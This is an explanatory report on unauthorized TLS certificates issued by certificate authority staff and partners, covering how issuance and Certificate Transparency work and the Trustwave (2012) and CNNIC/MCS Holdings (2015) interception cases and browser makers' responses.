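# Unauthorized certificates issued by certificate authority staff and partners

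## How certificates are issued and who can misuse the power to sign them

A certificate authority (CA) is an organization whose signature on a certificate makes web browsers accept that a public key belongs to a named website. A certificate is a signed statement that binds the key to a domain name, such as example.com, or to an IP address, for a stated period. Browsers rely on certificates whenever they open an encrypted connection, because encryption does not protect a user who is connected to an impostor.

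Misissuance occurs when a CA issues a certificate against the rules, especially without the domain owner's consent. Outsiders have caused it by breaking in or by fraud, but on several occasions since 2012 the CA's own staff, managers or business partners produced the certificates, using access the CA had given them. These cases are also relevant to some policy proposals that would have AI chips run only with a signed license, because whoever issued the licenses would hold a power much like a CA's.

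### What a browser checks

When a user opens example.com over an encrypted connection, the server sends its certificate. The browser checks that the name in the certificate matches the address the user requested and that the current date falls within the certificate's validity period. It then verifies the signature, a number that only the holder of the CA's private key could have computed from the certificate's text. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one letter of the certificate has changed.

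The browser must also check that the CA's key should be trusted, which usually takes more than one step. Every browser relies on a root store, a list of CA keys that the browser or operating system trusts by default. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the minimum rules for publicly trusted certificates, prohibit using these keys to sign ordinary website certificates. The keys instead sign certificates for subordinate (or intermediate) CAs, whose own keys then sign website certificates. The browser therefore follows a chain of trust from the website's certificate to the subordinate CA's, and through any further intermediates, until it reaches a key in its root store.

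A valid signature proves that the certificate was signed with the CA's key, but the browser cannot check whether anyone first confirmed that the applicant controls example.com.

According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an attacker with a false certificate also needs the matching private key, victims whose software trusts the CA that issued the certificate, and a way to intercept traffic between those victims and the real site. An unauthorized certificate whose private key never left a test machine is therefore much less dangerous than one installed in a device that reads other people's traffic, although a browser would accept both.

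### Why one CA can endanger every site

By default, a trusted CA can sign certificates for any domain in the world, including domains whose owners have never dealt with it. Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues (2024), in *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)*, treat this unrestricted certification as the root of the problem. Many keys have this power. Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2020), in *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs*, counted 149 root certificates in Mozilla's list in October 2019 and 325 in Microsoft's in July 2019, though one CA may own several. Even if the owner of example.com chooses a careful CA, a careless one that browsers trust can still sign a certificate for the domain, and browsers will accept it.

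A few measures limit a CA's power to issue certificates for any domain. A root CA can restrict a subordinate CA's certificate so that it works only for certain names. Key pinning protects particular sites by having the browser carry a list of acceptable keys for them. Domain owners can also publish a CAA record in the domain name system (DNS) listing the CAs that may issue for their domain, and CAs have been required to check for these records since 2017. But the CA does the checking itself, and Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues point out that nothing stops a misbehaving CA from ignoring what it finds. The CA's saved copies of the records can't settle a later dispute either, because ordinary DNS records have no signature or validity period.

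### From request to signature

When the owner of example.com wants a certificate, the owner's server generates a key pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key and domain name to a CA. The CA is not allowed to generate key pairs for customers' website certificates, which keeps the private keys away from CA staff. This protection is lost when a CA issues certificates to itself, which it needs to do for its own sites and for testing its systems. A test engineer who requests a certificate may control both the private key and the software that issues the certificate.

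The CA next checks that the applicant controls the domain. Commonly, it gives the applicant a random value to place in the domain's DNS records or in a file on the website, and the CA's systems then look for it. Since March 2025 they have had to look from several points on the internet, so that an attacker who diverts traffic near one of them does not fool the CA. A test engineer can bypass the whole check if the production system accepts names that staff type in by hand. A validation specialist, the employee who checks applicants, can record a check that never took place. Registration authorities (RAs), partners that check applicants on a CA's behalf, could do the same until August 2017, when a rule barring them from domain checks took effect.

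RAs may still check the applicant's identity. If the certificate will name an organization as well as a domain, the RA or the CA's own staff compare the application with government records, a reliable database, a lawyer's letter or the findings of a site visit. Extended validation (EV) certificates require the strictest checks. These checks depend on human judgment, and the people doing them can accept thin evidence or click past a warning. A manager can tell them to do so, or can change the procedure to allow it. The rules address this risk mainly through personnel requirements. The CA must verify the trustworthiness of everyone it engages for this work, and each validation specialist must pass an exam that the CA itself provides.

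Software then looks up the CAA records and lints the draft certificate, which means testing it for technical errors. A well-formed certificate for somebody else's domain still passes linting.

The CA's key sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs with the key but is built not to reveal it, which makes the key hard to steal. However, the HSM will sign a certificate for any domain, including a stranger's, if the request comes from an authorized system. The CA/Browser Forum's rules are stricter about protecting the key than about its everyday use. They require several people to generate a CA key and at least two to back it up, store it or recover it. A root key may sign only when an authorized person deliberately gives a direct command. For routine signing with a subordinate CA's key, the Baseline Requirements require multi-factor login on every account that can directly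 cause issuance, but their clause on how many people a task needs does not mention issuance. One person with the right account may therefore be enough to issue a certificate, unless the CA's own procedures or stricter rules for a particular class of certificate add two-person control.

The CA must also record what it did with each request, when, and which personnel took part, and keep those records for at least two years after the certificate expires. These records help an investigator who already knows which certificate to look up.

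A manager with authority over a root key can bypass the whole issuance sequence by using the key to sign a certificate for a subordinate CA that someone else controls. The subordinate can then carry out every step on its own premises, or skip some, and browsers will accept the certificates it issues. The rules hold the root CA responsible for the subordinate's compliance, as if the root CA had issued the certificates itself. The root CA therefore has a reason to choose subordinates carefully, but it cannot technically restrict what a subordinate signs unless it wrote limits into the subordinate's certificate.

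### Certificate Transparency

Certificates are issued inside companies, and for a long time outsiders learned of a misissued certificate only if they came across it in use. Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public, append-only logs that anyone can search for certificates that should not have been issued. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified the protocol.

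Before the CA signs the final certificate, it signs a precertificate, which has the same contents plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA then submits the precertificate to several logs. Each log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publish the entry within a fixed maximum delay. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate and signs that too. The specification treats a misissued precertificate the same as a misissued certificate, so a CA cannot excuse itself by claiming it never made the final version.

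The logs use a structure called a Merkle tree, which makes tampering visible. The operator computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until a single top hash covers the entire log. Altering or removing an old entry would change the top hash. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator provides only the neighboring hashes along the path from that entry to the top, at most three for a log of seven entries. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. It needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of *n* entries, or 31 for a billion entries.

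Someone still has to check the logs for unauthorized certificates. Monitors are programs that regularly fetch all new entries and pick out the names their users care about. If the owner of example.com sees a certificate that nobody at the company ordered, they can complain to the CA or to the browser makers. Other readers have a harder time spotting unauthorized certificates, because a log entry shows the domain and the issuing CA but not whether the domain's owner agreed.

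CAs submit their certificates to logs because browsers reject certificates that lack timestamps from them. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and the logs must have at least two different operators. Chrome rejects a certificate that was left out of the logs, but leaving it out does not break the rules of Chrome's root program. According to Korzhitskii and Carlsson, Chrome began requiring logging for EV certificates in 2015, and Chrome and Apple's products began requiring it for all new certificates in 2018. Before then, a CA could leave most of its certificates unlogged without any customer noticing.

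CT reveals misissuance but does not prevent it, as Laurie and his co-authors wrote in their introduction. An unauthorized certificate works as soon as it carries the signature and the timestamps, and it keeps working until somebody notices and acts. Cloudflare also notes that most DNS clients, unlike browsers, do not check for proof of logging. Chrome itself stops enforcing the requirement if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs. A timestamp is only a promise to publish, and the security vendor Hardenize has observed that a CA and two log operators could in theory collude to keep a certificate hidden. Google Chrome's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* describes a remedy in which the browser requests proof from the log that it published the entry, but such queries would disclose the user's browsing history to the log.

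### Rules, audits, revocation and root programs

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, writes the Baseline Requirements. The rules first took effect in July 2012. Version 2.2.8 came into force in June 2026, and the Forum lists a further release from September. According to the document, the rules bind a CA only once browser makers adopt and enforce them. The Forum also does not rule on violations, so Gable (2026), in *Recent incidents regarding recording Baseline Requirements version*, took a question about a possible violation to Mozilla's public mailing list.

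An independent auditor must examine each CA at least once a year, and the CA must publish the report. Between audits, the CA reviews a random sample of at least 3 percent of its new certificates every quarter. These reviews are more likely to catch repeated problems than a single unauthorized certificate, which has about a 3 percent chance of being sampled if the CA reviews only the minimum.

Revocation declares a certificate invalid before it expires. A CA has 24 hours to revoke once it has evidence that a domain check was unreliable, five days for most other breaches, and seven days if the certificate belongs to a subordinate CA. When the misuse came from inside, the organization at fault is also the one that has to revoke. Revocation also protects only users whose software checks for it. Shorter lifetimes limit the damage even from certificates that nobody detects, because they expire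 sooner. The maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each have a root program, the team and rules that determine which CAs are in its root store. The strongest sanction against a CA is for a root program to distrust it, so that the program's software stops accepting the CA's certificates, either all at once or from a certain date. Each program decides separately, so one may remove a CA from its store while another keeps it.

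### Stolen keys, deceived CAs and misused signing power

News reports often describe any CA that has produced bad certificates as "compromised". The word covers events that call for different defenses.

An outsider may steal a CA's key or seize the systems that use it. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare says the break-in prompted the introduction of CT. Network security and well-guarded keys are the natural defenses against such attacks.

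An applicant can also deceive a CA into signing a certificate for the wrong person, even when the CA has full control of its key and follows its procedures. Attackers have forged DNS records, taken over name servers and rerouted internet traffic to pass the domain check. Better checks help prevent this, such as the requirement to check a domain from several points on the internet.

Neither defense does much against insiders who issue certificates they have no right to issue, because they don't need to steal the key and can skip the check. An insider is any person or organization that a CA has equipped to bring about a signature that browsers accept. This includes engineers, validation staff and managers, as well as subordinate CAs and RAs, which may be separate companies in other countries. The term applies regardless of motive. A tester who enters a stranger's domain into a production system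 for convenience is an insider, and so is a manager who approves a subordinate CA for a paying customer, even if neither took a bribe. An outsider who takes over an employee's account is harder to classify, because the access belongs to an insider even if the employee doesn't know it is being used.

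## Trustwave, 2012: a certificate sold for reading employees' encrypted traffic

Trustwave, a Chicago security company that also ran a CA, sold a corporate customer a subordinate CA to read its employees' encrypted web traffic. The customer used it in a data loss prevention appliance, which inspects outgoing traffic for confidential material. In a blog post, Trustwave did not name the buyer but said it was not a government, an internet provider or a law enforcement agency. Nicholas Percoco, head of the company's SpiderLabs team, called the sale a one-time deal, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Warning Certificate Authorities About Issuing MITM SSL Certs* (2012).

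Trustwave chose to make the sale, audited the buyer and wrote a separate policy document for the new subordinate CA. Nobody is known to have stolen a key or bypassed a control at the company. The problem was that the buyer could now sign certificates for sites all over the web without their owners' agreement. In *Remove Trustwave Certificate(s) from trusted root certificates*, a user called mozilla_bugzilla asked for the company's removal and pointed out that Mozilla's policy already allowed it to exclude CAs that knowingly issue certificates without the knowledge of the parties named in them.

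### How the appliance posed as a website

An interception appliance sits between employees' computers and the internet. When an employee opens example.com, the network sends the connection to the appliance, which responds in place of the site. The appliance then opens a second encrypted connection to the real example.com, as a browser would.

The appliance still needs a certificate for example.com to show the employee. Its HSM generates a new key pair. The appliance then writes a certificate that binds the new public key to example.com and signs it with the subordinate CA's key. It sends the employee's browser this certificate and the subordinate CA's certificate, which Trustwave had signed. The chain ends at a Trustwave key in the root store, so the browser reports a secure connection.

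From then on, the browser encrypts everything with keys the appliance also has. The appliance decrypts the data and passes it to the DLP system, which applies the company's rules. The appliance then re-encrypts the data for the second connection and sends it to the real site. Replies come back the same way. According to Trustwave, each certificate's private key existed only as long as the request lasted. The appliance makes a new certificate for the next site the employee visits.

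According to *Trustwave announces name change* (2012), a post on a cryptography blog, every site's certificate now appeared to come from Trustwave, and an employee could have exposed the substitution by comparing these certificates with ones received outside the company. The post also noted that the vast majority of web users never look at certificates.

### The same appliance with a private CA

A company can intercept its employees' traffic without help from a public CA. It generates its own CA key, loads it into the appliance and adds the matching certificate to the root store of every machine it manages. The appliance then works as described above, but only those machines accept its certificates. A visitor who connects a phone to the office network sees a warning. Someone who copies the key can't use it against anyone outside the company.

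Steve Roylance of the CA GlobalSign recommended this method in *Subordinate-CAs from trusted roots for 'managing encrypted traffic'*, a mailing-list discussion begun by Tate (2012). He said GlobalSign had received several requests from large enterprises for the kind of subordinate CA that Trustwave sold, and had declined them all.

Customers asked for such certificates because the private method is laborious. Marsh Ray, a participant in the Mozilla debate, compared installing a root on the computers of more than 10,000 employees to a minor military operation. Some phones offered no way to add one, many applications kept their own root stores, and visitors came and went every day. He also suspected that some companies liked being able to intercept traffic on devices they did not administer. Christopher Soghoian, a security and privacy researcher, replied that spying on visitors was different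 from monitoring staff, since employees may have signed an agreement that discloses monitoring and a guest using the lobby Wi-Fi has not.

The price Trustwave charged is unknown. Lucky Green, a practitioner quoted in Tate's thread, put the list price of an ordinary in-house subordinate CA at $50,000 a year, or $35,000 for a customer who bargained near the end of the CA's financial year. The contracts allowed the CA to audit how many certificates the customer issued, but Green wrote that in over 30 years he had never seen a CA do so.

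### Trustwave's safeguards

Brian Trzupek, a manager at Trustwave, explained in the Mozilla Bugzilla discussion how the company had limited the risk. The subordinate CA's private key was stored in an HSM and could not be exported. The same HSM generated the keys for the imitation certificates, which no administrator could access. The customer presented its network usage policies to users. Trustwave had also audited the customer on site, paying particular attention to whether anyone could remove the appliances from the building and install them on another network.

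Sebastian Wiesinger, the networking specialist behind the mozilla_bugzilla account, asked what would have stopped the customer from routing other people's traffic through the appliance without moving it. Doing so requires no physical access, only a change to the network's configuration. He first suggested that a copy of the traffic would be enough, but withdrew the point because this kind of appliance must handle both sides of the connection. Trzupek drew on that correction, replying that the appliance could reach only users downstream of it and that the customer was not an internet provider and controlled nothing beyond its internal network.

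His answer makes the danger much narrower, since it would have been hard to intercept the traffic of strangers elsewhere on the internet. But visitors and anyone else whose traffic crossed the company's network were still exposed. The limit also depended on the customer's good behavior, because even with the key locked in its HSM, the box would have produced a certificate for any site whose traffic reached it. An auditor could confirm where the appliances were on the day of the visit, but not how the customer would route its traffic later.

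The certificate added no protection against misuse. A commenter posted a copy in the thread, taken from a policy document on Trustwave's website. It has the same serial number as one of the two certificates that Mozilla blocked, and it names Micros Systems, Inc., of Columbia, Maryland, as the holder, though Trustwave did not confirm in the thread that this was the customer. The certificate does not restrict domain names, and it permits one further layer of subordinate CAs beneath it. Another commenter had argued that a key locked in an HSM could still sign a certificate for a new CA whose key was stored elsewhere. It never became clear whether the appliance's software allowed this, and nobody produced evidence that the customer had misused the appliance in any of these ways.

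### How the sale became public

No outsider detected the interception. Trustwave disclosed it in a notice dated January 26, 2012, on its legal documents web page. Jacob Appelbaum copied the notice to a mailing list of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in a post titled *the CA sub-CA smoking gun* (Appelbaum, 2012). In the text he posted, Trustwave called such subordinate CAs a common practice among trusted CAs and announced that it would revoke all those it had issued, "due to events of the past year". Intruders had broken into DigiNotar in 2011. In a later blog post, Trustwave mentioned a single certificate.

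Trustwave disclosed the sale voluntarily but quietly. Patrick Tate noticed the page a week later and asked on Mozilla's policy list, on February 2, whether he was reading it correctly. Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's root program, said she first heard of the matter that day and that Trustwave contacted her soon after Tate's post. Some commenters guessed that Trustwave had come forward because an insider was about to reveal the sale or because something had gone wrong, but they offered no evidence.

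Existing oversight had missed the interception. In September 2011, after the DigiNotar break-in, Mozilla wrote to all its CAs, requiring them either to restrict outside subordinate CAs technically to particular domains or to list them with proof of an independent audit. Trustwave's external auditor had reviewed the issuance of the subordinate CA's certificate but did not know about the interception, because the audit did not cover how the certificate was used. The company's general policy statement did not mention the arrangement either. Trzupek said the details were in the separate document for that subordinate CA.

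Wilson said Trustwave created the subordinate CA in April 2011 and reissued its certificate once to make technical changes, but the copy posted in the thread became valid in April 2010. Depending on which date is right, the customer held a working certificate for about ten months or for nearly two years. CT did not yet exist, and the imitation certificates went only to browsers on the customer's network, so researchers scanning public websites would never have seen them.

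### Removal or probation

mozilla_bugzilla's request would have removed Trustwave's keys from the root store, so that Firefox rejected every certificate the company had sold. Soghoian supported it because of what Trustwave knew. CAs usually justify a subordinate CA for a corporate customer by saying that the customer needs many certificates for its own servers. Trustwave knew from the start that this one would sign for sites the customer did not own. The later change of heart did not undo the damage, he argued, and the fitting punishment was the death of its root certificate.

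Kai Engert, a developer of Mozilla's cryptographic library, thought a CA's knowledge of what its customer was doing was a poor basis for punishing it. He imagined an employee who sends Mozilla a false certificate for a large webmail site, made by an appliance at work. The CA behind it plausibly denies knowing about the practice. Mozilla could hardly tell whether the denial was true, so it would have to treat that CA and Trustwave alike. Any employee at such a customer could then bring down a CA by submitting one certificate.

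Engert thought a penalty that severe had to be announced first. He proposed giving all CAs about a month to revoke subordinate CAs they could not control, and putting Trustwave on probation, provided its appliance had stayed in a closed environment and no harm came to light. He disliked interception appliances and wrote that he would otherwise have joined the call for punishment.

Trustwave's case was easier to judge than Engert's imagined one because the company had admitted the purpose. Engert's stronger point was about fair warning, but the participants disagreed about whether CAs had received it. Eddy Nigg, of the rival CA StartCom, said the policy plainly required a CA to verify that whoever received a certificate controlled the domain, and that a CA unable to ensure this should not hand out subordinate CAs. Ray thought the policy left room for a CA to argue that some agreed uses were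 allowed. He pointed out that GeoTrust had until recently advertised a product called GeoRoot on its website.

In the discussion of Wilson (2012), *DRAFT CA Communication, Feb 2012*, Engert also worried that if the practice was as widespread as people claimed, immediately removing the CAs involved might cut off more than half of the secure web. But if the grace period showed that no other CA had done this, he added, Mozilla should probably remove Trustwave after all.

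Trustwave's best defense was that it had come forward. In the policy discussion, Jan Schejbal wanted no punishment provided the disclosure was voluntary, and Al Billings argued on the mailing list Full Disclosure that a penalty would only convince others to keep quiet. Opponents answered that a CA could then sell whatever it liked and apologize later. One of them proposed to congratulate Trustwave and remove it anyway, trusting that Mozilla would find the remaining offenders in the wild. Jeffrey Walton complained in *Trustwave and Mozilla (Resolved)* (2012) that leniency amounted to a reward. Leniency was also hard on competitors such as Comodo, which had refused a similar request. Comodo's chief executive told reporters that it had turned down a "sizeable offer".

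The amnesty argument depends on how likely an offender is to be caught. In early 2012 detection was unlikely, since nobody had caught Trustwave, and a CA with a similar customer could reasonably expect to avoid detection by saying nothing. Ray suggested making detection more likely by having Firefox watch for unfamiliar subordinate CAs and send the evidence to Mozilla. Without such a mechanism, removing Trustwave would mostly have discouraged other CAs from publishing notices.

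Mozilla had few options between removing Trustwave and doing nothing. Schejbal suggested limiting the length of the certificate chains that Firefox accepted from Trustwave, so that the company could not sell any more subordinate CAs. Engert replied that this would not work, because a CA needs at least one intermediate for its own use and a browser cannot tell who holds an intermediate's key. Schejbal then proposed that every CA use a separate intermediate to sign its customers' subordinate CAs, so that Mozilla could block that intermediate without affecting the CA's other certificates.

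### What Mozilla did

Mozilla kept Trustwave as a trusted certificate authority. Wilson called a "death sentence" extreme, and Johnathan Nightingale, then Mozilla's director of Firefox engineering, told eWeek that the company had disclosed and revoked the certificate voluntarily. Wilson eventually closed the removal request as WONTFIX, Mozilla's label for a change it has decided not to make.

Mozilla blocked the subordinate CA in its browser. In *Update Mozilla to NSS 3.13.3 (and mozilla-10 will need NSPR 4.9)*, KaiE added a version of the cryptographic library that rejects both of the CA's certificates to Firefox 11 and 12 and to the long-term support edition of Firefox 10. Trustwave had already revoked the certificates, one on February 10 and the other on February 15, about two weeks or more after its notice. Revocation alone was a weak remedy because a browser has to fetch revocation data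 over the network, and the company running the appliance could block that request, while a rejection built into the browser works even if the request is blocked.

On February 17, *Mozilla Communication* (Wilson, 2012) told every CA in Mozilla's root program that no subordinate CA could be used to intercept traffic for domains its holder did not control. CAs had to reply by March 2 and, by April 27, revoke any subordinate CA that could be used this way and destroy the HSM holding its key. If a subordinate CA was found intercepting traffic after that date, Mozilla might remove the root behind it, the same CA's other roots, and the roots of other companies that had cross-signed that CA's certificates. Nightingale's *Message to Certificate Authorities about Subordinate CAs* stressed that interception was unacceptable even on a closed network, which had been Trustwave's main justification.

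Mozilla had softened the text. In her February 12 draft, Wilson wrote that Mozilla "will remove" an offender's root, but in the final version Mozilla promised action "including and up to" removal. She had planned to allow two to three months, because large companies would need time to install private roots on tens of thousands of devices. Schejbal objected that they could stop intercepting until they were ready, and asked for two weeks at most. Engert came to accept one month. The final deadline allowed ten weeks.

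Schejbal also wanted the customers' names published. Engert feared that CAs would spend weeks consulting lawyers about confidentiality clauses, and Mozilla asked only for the data it needed to block the certificates.

Stephen Schultze, another regular on the policy list, found a larger gap in the replies Mozilla let CAs choose from. A CA could answer that its subordinate CAs were "technically and/or contractually" restricted to domains they controlled. Schultze wrote that Mozilla and its users could not enforce such a contract or even know what was in it. He preferred a pending amendment to Mozilla's policy, under which a CA would have to restrict an outside subordinate CA to named domains or disclose it publicly and have it audited. Wilson agreed that the amendment should be completed soon, and confirmed that a contract would not release a CA from responsibility if its customer broke the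 rules.

### What the other CAs and browser makers did

Wilson published the replies on March 5. *An update on the TLS MITM situation*, a follow-up on the same cryptography blog, reported that most CAs said they had no outside subordinate CAs or had restricted them. Verizon Business, KEYNECTIS and GlobalSign asked for more time, and KEYNECTIS was inspecting its customers in person. GlobalSign's delay may have been innocent, since Roylance had said in February that the company was moving its in-house customers to restricted subordinate CAs by July. The post concluded that, if the replies were true, Trustwave was the only CA that had sold certificates for interception.

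That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what people in the industry had been saying. Trustwave itself had called the practice common. Peter Gutmann, a security researcher quoted in Tate's thread, said he held a certificate for google.com made by such an appliance under another intermediate CA, but he had promised not to reveal whose it was. The CAs reported on themselves, and one of the permitted answers relied on contracts nobody else could read. Either some of them had quietly ended the practice before replying, or it was rarer than people believed. The published evidence does not settle which. Mozilla did not return to Engert's suggestion that a lone offender should be removed.

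Mozilla was the only major browser maker to take public action, as *An update on the TLS MITM situation* complained. A subscriber to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's list wrote in *the CA sub-CA smoking gun* that Google had banned such certificates in its own root requirements some weeks earlier, but he cited no document. Red Hat, which makes a version of Linux, added Mozilla's block to its own system in June 2012, according to Sidhpurwala (2012) in *nss*.

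Mozilla's threat of removal did not end the practice. In 2013, well after the April 2012 deadline, an intermediate under ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, issued a certificate for an interception appliance. Mozilla again withdrew trust from the intermediate, according to Red Hat's *nss* (2013). Two years later an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, put a subordinate CA's key into a similar proxy.

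## CNNIC and MCS Holdings, 2015: signing power lent to an unprepared partner

MCS Holdings (Mideast Communication Systems) was a Cairo company that supplied network security products and hoped to become a CA. Early in 2015 it approached the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the registry for .cn domain names. CNNIC was also a CA, with keys in every major root store. On March 19 it gave MCS a subordinate CA for testing. The next day, Google learned that MCS's key had signed certificates for several Google domains.

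Unlike Trustwave, CNNIC had not sold a subordinate CA for interception. MCS had promised in its contract to issue certificates only for its own domains, but CNNIC took no other precaution before giving a newcomer the power to sign certificates for any site on the web.

### A test certificate that worked for any domain

Richard Barnes of Mozilla opened a public debate about the case in *Consequences of mis-issuance under CNNIC* (2015), where An Yin, CNNIC's product manager for certificates, answered questions. An Yin explained that CNNIC and MCS had agreed on a two-week test certificate, which MCS could use only for domains it had registered. CNNIC had limited what the certificates could be used for, but not the domain names they could contain. Gervase Markham of Mozilla gathered that CNNIC's system could not yet write name limits into a certificate, and An Yin confirmed that CNNIC was working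 on it.

The certificate was valid from March 19 to April 3, according to the dates Markham copied from it. That is 15 days, although Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) gives its lifetime as 23 days.

After the Trustwave debate, Mozilla adopted the rule that Stephen Schultze had favored. It required CNNIC either to restrict MCS's subordinate CA to named domains or to disclose it and have it audited before it issued any certificates, and CNNIC did neither. MCS had no practice statement (the document in which a CA explains how it operates) and no approved procedure for generating its key, and no auditor had checked whether it was ready. CNNIC's own practice statement made no provision for outside subordinate CAs, and An Yin said this was the first one CNNIC had issued.

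CNNIC argued that a contract was enough for a test certificate and that it would discuss formal arrangements with its auditors in April. But browsers treat a test certificate like any other if it chains to a trusted root. CNNIC also couldn't claim it didn't know the rules, because it had told Mozilla in 2012 that it never issued subordinate CAs to third parties, and in 2014 that its three subordinate CAs were all internal.

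### How the key ended up in a proxy

MCS told Mozilla that CNNIC had given it no guidance on protecting the key. MCS planned to run some tests before building a secure system for a longer-lived subordinate CA. Meanwhile, it kept the key in what it considered its most secure equipment, a Palo Alto Networks firewall that could also intercept encrypted traffic. Kathleen Wilson, who still ran Mozilla's root program, said MCS had used the firewall to create its certificate request and meant to move the key to a CA server afterward.

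According to MCS's account, quoted by An Yin (2015), the company received the certificate on a Thursday and began testing in its lab the same day. The firewall was set to act as a proxy and generate certificates for the sites people visited. On Friday and Saturday, the Egyptian weekend, an engineer browsed the web with Google Chrome on a lab computer. The firewall intercepted the traffic, as the appliance at Trustwave's customer had done.

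In the passage An Yin quoted, MCS did not explain how the proxy came to use the new key. CNNIC said it might need more technical details on that point. Charles Reiss, a participant in the debate, asked whether it was a sign of bad faith to put the key in a device built to issue certificates without checking domains. Markham noted that such firewalls have a legitimate use with a company's private CA.

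It was also unclear how badly MCS had stored the key. Adam Langley (2015) wrote in Google's notice about the case, *Maintaining digital certificate security*, that MCS should have kept it in a suitable HSM. Peter Bowen, another participant, found that the firewall had an official security certification, but its overall grade was one level below the minimum in the Baseline Requirements. A better HSM would not have prevented the incident if the proxy could still get signatures from it.

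### How key pinning exposed the certificates

With key pinning, the browser carries a list of acceptable keys for certain domains. When a server presents a certificate for one of those domains, the browser follows the chain to its root store as usual, then looks for a listed key in that chain. If it finds none, the browser refuses the connection even though every signature is valid. It can also report the chain to its maker.

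In MCS's lab, the firewall's imitation certificate chained through MCS's subordinate CA to CNNIC's root. The chain would have passed the ordinary check, but it contained no key that Google had approved for its domains. MCS said that Chrome reported the misuse to Google. Langley wrote only that Google became aware of the certificates on March 20, but a report from the browser would explain why detection took just a day.

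According to Langley, pinning protected users of ChromeOS, Firefox 33 or later, and Chrome on Windows, OS X and Linux. Almost all other browsers and operating systems would have accepted the false Google certificates. Even Chrome would have accepted a false certificate for a site without pins, because it had no list of keys to compare with the chain. Langley thought false certificates for other sites probably existed.

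Detection therefore depended on which browser the engineer used and which sites they opened. If the engineer had used another browser or had not visited a pinned site, the certificate might well have expired on April 3 before anyone outside noticed. Mozilla doubted that an audit would have found it. The certificate was valid only for a short period between audits, so an auditor would have had to come across it in a later sample, and many auditors might not have reported a problem with an expired certificate.

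Langley presented the case as an argument for Certificate Transparency (CT). Jeremy Rowley also argued in the Mozilla debate that mandatory logging would have revealed the misissuance much sooner. Markham wasn't convinced. A log entry for MCS's subordinate CA would not have looked like misissuance, and Google had found the false certificates quickly without CT. But CT could have helped with sites that had no pins. A proxy that makes certificates on the spot would not normally submit them to logs, so a browser that required log timestamps would have rejected them.

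Pinning did not become a general defense. Browser makers also offered HTTP Public Key Pinning, which let any site send its own list to visitors' browsers, but an owner who lost the pinned keys could lock out returning visitors. Chrome dropped the feature in 2019 and Firefox in 2020, though both kept built-in lists for selected sites.

### Blocking MCS's certificate

Google alerted CNNIC and the other browser makers, and blocked MCS's certificate in Chrome by adding it to a list of revoked certificates that the browser downloads. CNNIC revoked the certificate on Sunday, March 22. An Yin said CNNIC acted as soon as it heard from Microsoft and Apple. Wilson said CNNIC notified her the same day, before she contacted it.

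Langley published Google's notice on Monday, March 23. Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one CNNIC Intermediate Certificate* (2015) announced the same day that Firefox 37 would reject the certificate using a similar list, OneCRL. On Tuesday, Microsoft's *Improperly Issued Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2015) announced that the company was withdrawing trust from MCS's subordinate CA. According to CIO's *Microsoft blacklists latest rogue SSL certificates, Mozilla mulls sanctions for issuer*, this protected Internet Explorer and all other programs that used the Windows root store. Apple made no public statement that week, according to GreatFire, a group that campaigns against Chinese censorship.

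These measures stopped MCS, but CNNIC could still sign a certificate for another subordinate CA.

### Limiting a CA to certain domains

Barnes first proposed that Mozilla accept CNNIC's certificates only for certain domains. He doubted that better procedures at CNNIC would be enough, because its customer had caused the misissuance.

Mozilla had used name limits in 2013 against the French agency ANSSI after a similar incident. ANSSI had issued a subordinate CA to another government office, which wanted to block websites it considered unsafe. That office created a further subordinate CA and loaded it into its own firewall. Microsoft's *Improperly Issued Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2013) identified the office as the Treasury directorate. The directorate had broken ANSSI's policy, and ANSSI revoked the certificate after finding out. Mozilla then restricted ANSSI's roots to domains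 ending in .fr or one of 12 suffixes for French overseas territories, such as .gp for Guadeloupe, so Firefox would no longer accept a google.com certificate from ANSSI or its subordinates.

The remedy suited CNNIC less well. Markham posted counts, drawn from sources including CT logs, of 481 CNNIC certificates for .cn names and 203 for .com names. Limiting CNNIC to Chinese domain endings would have cut off its .com customers, but allowing .com as well would have left google.com exposed.

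Markham also disputed Barnes's reasoning, arguing that if a CA could do nothing to stop its customers from misusing subordinate CAs, Mozilla should either ban CAs from issuing them to customers or stop blaming CNNIC. Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer, argued that CNNIC had already broken the rules when it gave an unaudited company an unrestricted certificate, and that this would have been true even if MCS had never connected the key to a proxy.

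Kai Engert had favored probation for Trustwave. He now quoted Mozilla's February 2012 warning and wrote that he had hoped the next offender would face more than a limit on domain endings.

### A cutoff date and a list of old certificates

Removing CNNIC's roots at once would have broken the websites that had bought its certificates in good faith. Bowen suggested that browsers keep accepting existing certificates and reject new ones. They could do this by checking each certificate's start date or by carrying a list of those already issued.

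Sleevi pointed out that the CA could get around the first method by backdating new certificates, since it writes the start date itself. Markham thought a threat of immediate removal might deter CNNIC from doing so. A list would give firmer protection because a backdated certificate would not be on it. Bowen counted 219 unexpired CNNIC certificates in the CT logs. Their serial numbers came to only about 4 kilobytes, but he worried about sending even that much to millions of browsers.

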